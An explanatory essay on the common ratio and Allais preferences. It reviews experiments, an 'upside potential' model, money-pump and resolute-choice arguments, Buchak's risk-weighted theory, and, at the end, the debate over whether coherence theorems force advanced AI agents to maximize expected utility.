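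The comparison with the mixture is harder for cumulative prospect theory to explain. At p = 0.3 and r = 0.1, x is $9, and the mixture gives a 90% chance of $9, a 3% chance of y and a 7% chance of nothing. With the same parameters, the theory predicts answers of about $32 for A and B, $27 for A and the mixture, and $17 for C and D. The actual averages were about $37, $24 and $33, respectively. Participants were more willing to take a small share of the risk in place of a sure $9 than to take the riskier of two long shots. This is a reversed common consequence preference, because the two choices differ only in what both options pay in the remaining 90% of cases, which is $9 in the choice between A and the mixture and nothing in the choice between C and D.

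Across much of the range, participants on average showed a common ratio preference, a reversed common consequence preference and a preference for mixtures. None of the leading models that McGranaghan and colleagues examined allows all three at once. They also fitted both versions of prospect theory with a much more flexible weighting function, but the fit remained poor.

They do not include regret theory in their table, but its prediction is easy to work out. With probability 1 − r the mixture pays the same as A, so there is nothing to regret. Otherwise the person faces the original comparison between A and B. The answers for B and for the mixture should therefore be equal, but they averaged $37 and $24.

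Responses varied a lot around these averages. The most common pattern, showing all three preferences, accounted for only 14.6% of responses. Just 21% showed both the common ratio and the common consequence preference, which most of the theories treat as the normal case. Some of this variation is noise, and some participants may have drifted towards the middle of the list of amounts. But the same people also made ordinary choices, and the averages there followed the same pattern. The researchers had picked the prizes for these choices so that noise would push the results up about as often as down.

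The results look more favourable to a common ratio preference than those in the team's 2024 paper, partly because the questions were different. Most valuations in the 2024 paper were of the smaller prize, but participants in the newer experiment always stated the larger one, because varying the smaller prize would have changed both sides of the comparison with the mixture. The researchers found slightly more cases of the preference than in the 2024 paper, especially at r = 0.1, which that paper did not cover. The bias from curved utility also runs the other way here. If a risk-averse person's answers are noisier for C and D, the noise raises the average amount they state for that pair, which hides a common ratio preference instead of creating one. That bias therefore cannot easily explain the $6 differences in the first row.

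### Upside potential

Since no existing model fitted, McGranaghan and colleagues proposed one of their own. They suggest that people care about expected utility and also about a lottery's "upside potential", which is the total chance of winning something multiplied by an expected valuation of the winnings. If v(y) is that valuation for a prize y, a lottery that pays y with probability p is worth

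p × u(y) + p² × v(y).

Dividing the chance of winning by four divides the first term by four and the second by sixteen. The squared term makes people cautious, so they become less cautious as the chances shrink. In the simplest case, where u and v both equal the prize, A is worth 3,000 + 3,000 = 6,000 and B is worth 3,200 + 2,560 = 5,760, so the person chooses A. C is worth 750 + 187.5 = 937.5 and D is worth 800 + 160 = 960, so the person chooses D.

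The model can also explain the preference for mixtures. A mixture of A and B offers a better chance of winning something than B does, and a larger possible prize than A does. Someone who finds A and B equally good may therefore prefer the mixture to either one.

With u equal to the prize and a flexible, S-shaped v, the model explains 76% of the variation in the experiment's 60 average valuations. This fit is limited evidence for the model, because the researchers built it after seeing the data and fitted it to the same averages. A better sign is that the model links attitudes to risk with the common ratio preference, which it was not designed to do. When u is proportional to the prize, people who are cautious between A and B should have a common ratio preference, and people who seek risk there should have the reverse. In the experiment, 69% of the cautious cases and 55% of the risk-seeking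 ones matched this prediction.

The researchers acknowledge gaps in their model. They count any positive amount as a win, which is natural when the alternative is nothing, but they have no general rule for lotteries with losses or several decent prizes. A prize of $30 might also feel like much less of a win if the other prizes were ten times larger. The model also has trouble explaining the reversal that Kahneman and Tversky found without a sure prize. When two lotteries have the same average winnings and u is proportional to the prize, only their squared terms differ. Dividing both chances by 450 shrinks both of those terms by the same factor, so the preference between the lotteries doesn't change. The model can produce the reversal only if utility grows faster than the prize, whereas economists usually assume it grows more slowly.

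## Is it irrational to have these preferences?

All these theories describe the common ratio preference, but none of them establishes whether it is irrational. The usual argument against the preference combines the two choices into one sequence. You first face a draw with a 75% chance of ending the game with nothing. If the game continues, you choose between A (3,000 for sure) and B (an 80% chance of 4,000). Planning to take A gives you a 25% chance of 3,000, which is C. Planning to take B gives you a 20% chance of 4,000, which is D. So before the draw, someone who prefers A to B and D to C plans to take B, but after surviving the draw, they want A. They lack dynamic consistency, which means carrying out the plan you preferred at the start when you reach each later choice.

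### The money pump

Changing your mind like this can cost you money. Suppose you hold C, as a ticket that gives you A if you survive the draw. You prefer D, so you pay a small fee to swap it for a ticket that gives you B instead. You survive, and now you prefer A, so you pay again to swap back. You end up with what your original ticket would have given you, minus both fees. This is a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable at the time but together leave you with a sure loss.

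Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in the blog post *The Allais Paradox*, built a pump of this kind from a choice between $24,000 for sure and a 33/34 chance of $27,000. Multiplying both chances by 0.34 gives a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000. At noon, a die roll ends the game with probability 66%. If the game continues, a switch determines at 12:05 which option the player gets. The switch starts at the sure $24,000. A player who will pay a penny to act on each preference pays one before noon to move the switch to the gamble and, if the game continues after the roll, another to move it back.

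The pump works only on people who meet three conditions. They judge their options only by what can still happen, which decision theorists call separability. They also treat a plan as equivalent to any one-off lottery with the same final probabilities. Otherwise, we couldn't infer which plan they prefer from their preference for D over C. And they don't look ahead, or they would realize before noon that they are paying for a setting they will soon undo.

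One of Yudkowsky's readers made that last point, and would leave the switch alone. Another was happy to pay both pennies, comparing them to insurance premiums, which people don't regret just because they stayed healthy. But insurance pays out in some circumstances, whereas the two pennies buy nothing whatever the die shows.

Several readers thought certainty had a value of its own. If so, A is really "$24,000 and peace of mind", and preferring both A and D doesn't violate the independence axiom. A person who thinks this way has no reason to pay the first penny. They know the peace of mind will be available if the game continues, so they already want the switch at A before noon. They prefer D to C only when C is a one-off lottery that never offers certainty, so they don't treat the plan and the one-off lottery as equivalent.

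In the comments on a follow-up post, *Zut Allais!* (2008), some readers objected that averages matter only in the long run, and this was a once-in-a-lifetime offer. Another reader replied that people face many different one-off gambles over a lifetime, and those results average out too. The money pump works whoever is right, because it takes the pennies in a single round. Yudkowsky added that expected utility theory treats an increase in probability from 0.99 to almost 1 as the same size as one from 0.33 to 0.34. If you measure the increases some other way, learning the result of a die roll changes how large they seem, which can switch your preferences.

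### Looking ahead

A person who looks ahead avoids the money pump easily. They predict that they will want A after the draw, so they keep C and pay nothing. They still don't get D, the lottery they preferred at the start.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson agrees that a money pump proves little if it works only on people who don't look ahead, and describes one that works on people who do. With Kahneman and Tversky's numbers, it would work as follows.

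You start with a ticket that gives you B if you survive the draw. You know that if you survive, someone will offer to swap B for A, free of charge. Before the draw, you can pay 10 pounds to cancel that offer. If you don't pay, you will accept the swap, so your ticket is worth C to you. If you pay, you get D minus 10 pounds. You therefore pay if you prefer D to C by more than 10 pounds. But you could have had D for nothing by not paying and then declining the swap, which would have left you 10 pounds richer whatever happened in the draws.

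The payment is sensible given what you know about your later choice, and people often pay to remove a temptation. Gustafsson accepts that such a payment can be reasonable, but blames the preferences that make it necessary. Blaming them requires the further principle that rational preferences should never make you pay for something you could have kept for free when you knew every offer in advance. Someone who likes security might reject this principle and treat the 10 pounds as the price of living with their preferences. Their position is weaker than that of the person who keeps C and pays nothing, because they now have to defend a loss.

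### Sticking to the plan

The other way to avoid paying is to decline the cancellation and then take B as planned. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach, known as resolute choice, in 1990. A resolute person gets D without paying anything, but gives up separability, because what they do after the draw depends on what they planned before it.

The economist Mark Machina reached a similar conclusion in 1989. As *Are Bygones Bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2010) describes the procedure, a person who survives the draw evaluates each option as part of the whole sequence, including the 75% chance of nothing already faced. Taking A still counts as C and taking B still counts as D, so someone who prefers D to C takes B. Machina argued that risks already borne can matter to what a person wants now. His well-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She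 would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child. After one child wins the toss, she doesn't want to toss again, although she faces the same choice between giving the treat to a child and tossing a coin.

The toss matters to the mother because it made the result fair, but it's much harder to see why surviving a draw should make an 80% chance of 4,000 more attractive. Someone following Machina also has to decide which past risks to count. Everyone who faces A and B today has already survived many other risks, and counting them all could turn an ordinary choice between A and B into a choice between two tiny chances. An expected utility maximizer can ignore this history because the common factor cancels.

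Gustafsson asks what resolute choosers prefer when they reach the choice. If they still prefer A, they are acting against their own preference, and their reason for planning to take B no longer applies because the draw is over. If making the plan has led them to prefer B, they avoid the money pump only by abandoning the preference that the argument was meant to criticize. If making the plan prevents them from taking A, they had an extra option at the start, binding themselves to B, which was not part of the original problem.

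A resolute chooser could also say that they care about keeping to their plans, so they prefer "B, as planned" to "A, after changing my mind". Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake, but acknowledges that this claim goes beyond formal decision theory, because it restricts what people may reasonably want. Many people seem to value being someone who follows through. If it is reasonable to value this, the outcomes include more than money, and their choices needn't violate independence.

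Peter Hammond's 1988 argument does not rely on payments. *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence* (Hey and Paradiso, 1999) describes his requirement that consequences alone explain a person's choices. Two problems that offer the same probabilities of the same final results must therefore lead to equivalent choices. The sequence offers the same final probabilities as C and D, so a person who prefers D must plan to take B and then take it. But after the draw, only the results of A and B are still possible, so a person who prefers A must take A. A person with the common ratio preference cannot do both. The argument is valid, but Machina would deny that only the remaining results matter after the draw. Hammond therefore shows what a defender of the preference must give up, but offers little reason to keep it.

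### A defence of caring about risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak offered a different defence in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Buchak argues that you can know how much you value each outcome and how likely it is without having settled how far the chance of doing well makes up for the risk of doing badly. Reasonable people can differ on this. Buchak uses the formula of rank-dependent utility, but interprets the weights as a legitimate attitude to risk instead of a distortion of the probabilities.

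If a person weights probabilities by w(p) = p/(2 − p) and has utility equal to the prize, A is worth 3,000 and B about 2,667, while C is worth about 429 and D about 444. The person therefore chooses A over B and D over C. The theory permits this common ratio preference, but a general dislike of risk isn't enough to produce it. Someone who weights each probability by its square is also cautious, but never reverses their preference, because r still cancels.

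One objection is that these preferences can give you a reason to avoid free information, which an expected utility maximizer never has. Suppose you can choose between C and D now, or wait at no cost to see whether you survive the draw and then choose between A and B. If you wait and survive, you will take A, so waiting amounts to choosing C. Since you prefer D, you would rather choose now, and would even pay to do so. Buchak accepts this consequence and argues that declining evidence can be rational. But the objection adds little to Gustafsson's pump, because in both cases you pay to stop your later self from choosing A. If that payment is reasonable in one case, it should be reasonable in the other.

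### What people do in sequences

Kahneman and Tversky presented the sequence to 141 people, who had to choose before the first stage began. Of these, 78% chose the sure 3,000, close to the 80% who chose A in the ordinary version and far above the 35% who chose C. Most people apparently ignored the first stage, which their choice could not affect. People who think this way won't pay the first fee in the money pump, because they already want A before the draw. They avoid the pump because they don't treat the plan as equivalent to the one-off lottery.

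In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) separated the assumptions that connect the ordinary versions of the two choices into four principles of dynamic choice. Someone who obeyed all four could not have a common ratio preference. In the paper's experiment, which used real money, people violated timing independence, the principle that it makes no difference whether you commit to an option before the draw or choose after it. Most theories of sequential choice assume this principle, including many that give up the independence axiom.

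Hey and Paradiso found that people also put different values on the two versions. They had 40 students bid to play various problems. One problem offered a 30% chance of £4 or a 24% chance of £12. The average bid was £4.51 when players could choose after the first draw, £2.42 when they had to commit beforehand, and £3.92 when the problem was a one-off choice. Two other sets of problems gave the same order. The amounts are hard to take seriously, since even the better option in this problem paid only £2.88 on average. In another set, students bid an average of £7.77 for a problem whose better option paid £2.40 on average. The direction is still interesting, because Gustafsson's pump works only on people who will pay to give up a later choice, and these students bid less when they had to commit.

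The 2010 experiment by Cubitt and colleagues tested Machina's idea that past risks affect later choices. Each participant made one real choice between £8 for sure and an 80% chance of £14. One group chose straight away. A second group first had to get through a single draw with a 25% chance of success, and a third had to get through six smaller risks with the same overall chance. If Machina's procedure described people with the common ratio preference, those who got through the earlier risks should have gambled more often than the first group.

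| Before the choice | People who reached the choice | Share who gambled |
|---|---|---|
| No draw | 48 | 56% |
| One draw | 50 | 48% |
| Six draws | 46 | 52% |

The survivors gambled slightly less often, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The groups were small, but the predicted effect was large. When the same participants answered hypothetical questions, 53% preferred an 80% chance of £12 to £8 for sure, and 88% preferred the larger prize after the researchers divided both chances by 20. An increase close to that 35-point difference would have been visible. With both groups of survivors pooled, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a fall of 24 percentage points to a rise of 11. When the researchers asked the 144 people who made the real choice to explain it, only four mentioned anything that had happened earlier.

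So people mostly seem to obey separability, the principle that McClennen and Machina would have them give up. This means resolute choice poorly describes how ordinary people with the common ratio preference avoid a series of choices that leaves them worse off, but it doesn't show that rationality requires separability.

Another way to test whether a preference is a mistake is to ask the people who have it. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). Participants first said which general rules, including independence, they wanted their decisions to follow, with money depending on their answers. They then chose between lotteries, and the experimenters showed them where their choices conflicted with rules they had endorsed. Many participants wanted to follow the rules and revised their choices to fit. Allais defined rationality partly by how sensible people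 choose, so by his own standard these revisions are some evidence that the original choices were mistakes. The evidence is not conclusive, because showing people a conflict may pressure them to remove it, and an abstract rule can sound compelling to someone who hasn't yet seen which choices it rules out.

### Must a coherent agent maximize expected utility?

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility, not just one with the common ratio preference, is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if it is worse than another in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. These writers argue that advanced artificial agents will avoid such strategies, and so will maximize expected utility.

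Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reviewed the results usually cited and found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losing money. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and complete (the agent can rank any two options, counting ties as a ranking).

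In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the post, a critic gave a short proof that an agent with a price for every possible switch must avoid certain cycles in its preferences if nobody can money-pump it. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that avoiding cycles is a much weaker requirement than maximizing expected utility. The critic agreed that no coherence theorems exist in Thornley's sense, but thought his definition strange, because English summaries of theorems normally leave out some assumptions. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious error.

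A later post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the broad claim more precisely and gives a counterexample. A player can refuse to play, or can pick a whole number and win unless it matches a hidden one. Refusing is not dominated, since any number might be the hidden one. But whatever probabilities the player assigns, some numbers are so unlikely to match that an expected utility maximizer would play and pick one of them. One commenter objected that a player who turns down every good bet because losing is possible is still doing something wrong. That may be right, but the rule against dominated strategies doesn't by itself explain why.

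Thornley mainly doubts completeness. Someone may be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, and may still be unable to when a dollar is added to the egg. That person might trade the egg and a dollar for the album, and then trade the album for the egg alone. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. This rules out the second trade without ever requiring the person to act against a preference, because they have no preference between the album and the egg.

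Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms depend on completeness. This is true of the argument for the full independence axiom, but the pump described above doesn't assume completeness. It works against anyone who strictly prefers A to B and D to C. Thornley's policy doesn't help that person, because they could avoid the fee only by taking B while strictly preferring A, and the policy never requires that kind of choice. So an agent with incomplete preferences may have a good answer to the claim that it must maximize expected utility, but someone with the common ratio preference still has to reject separability, refuse to treat the plan as equivalent to D, or defend paying the fee.
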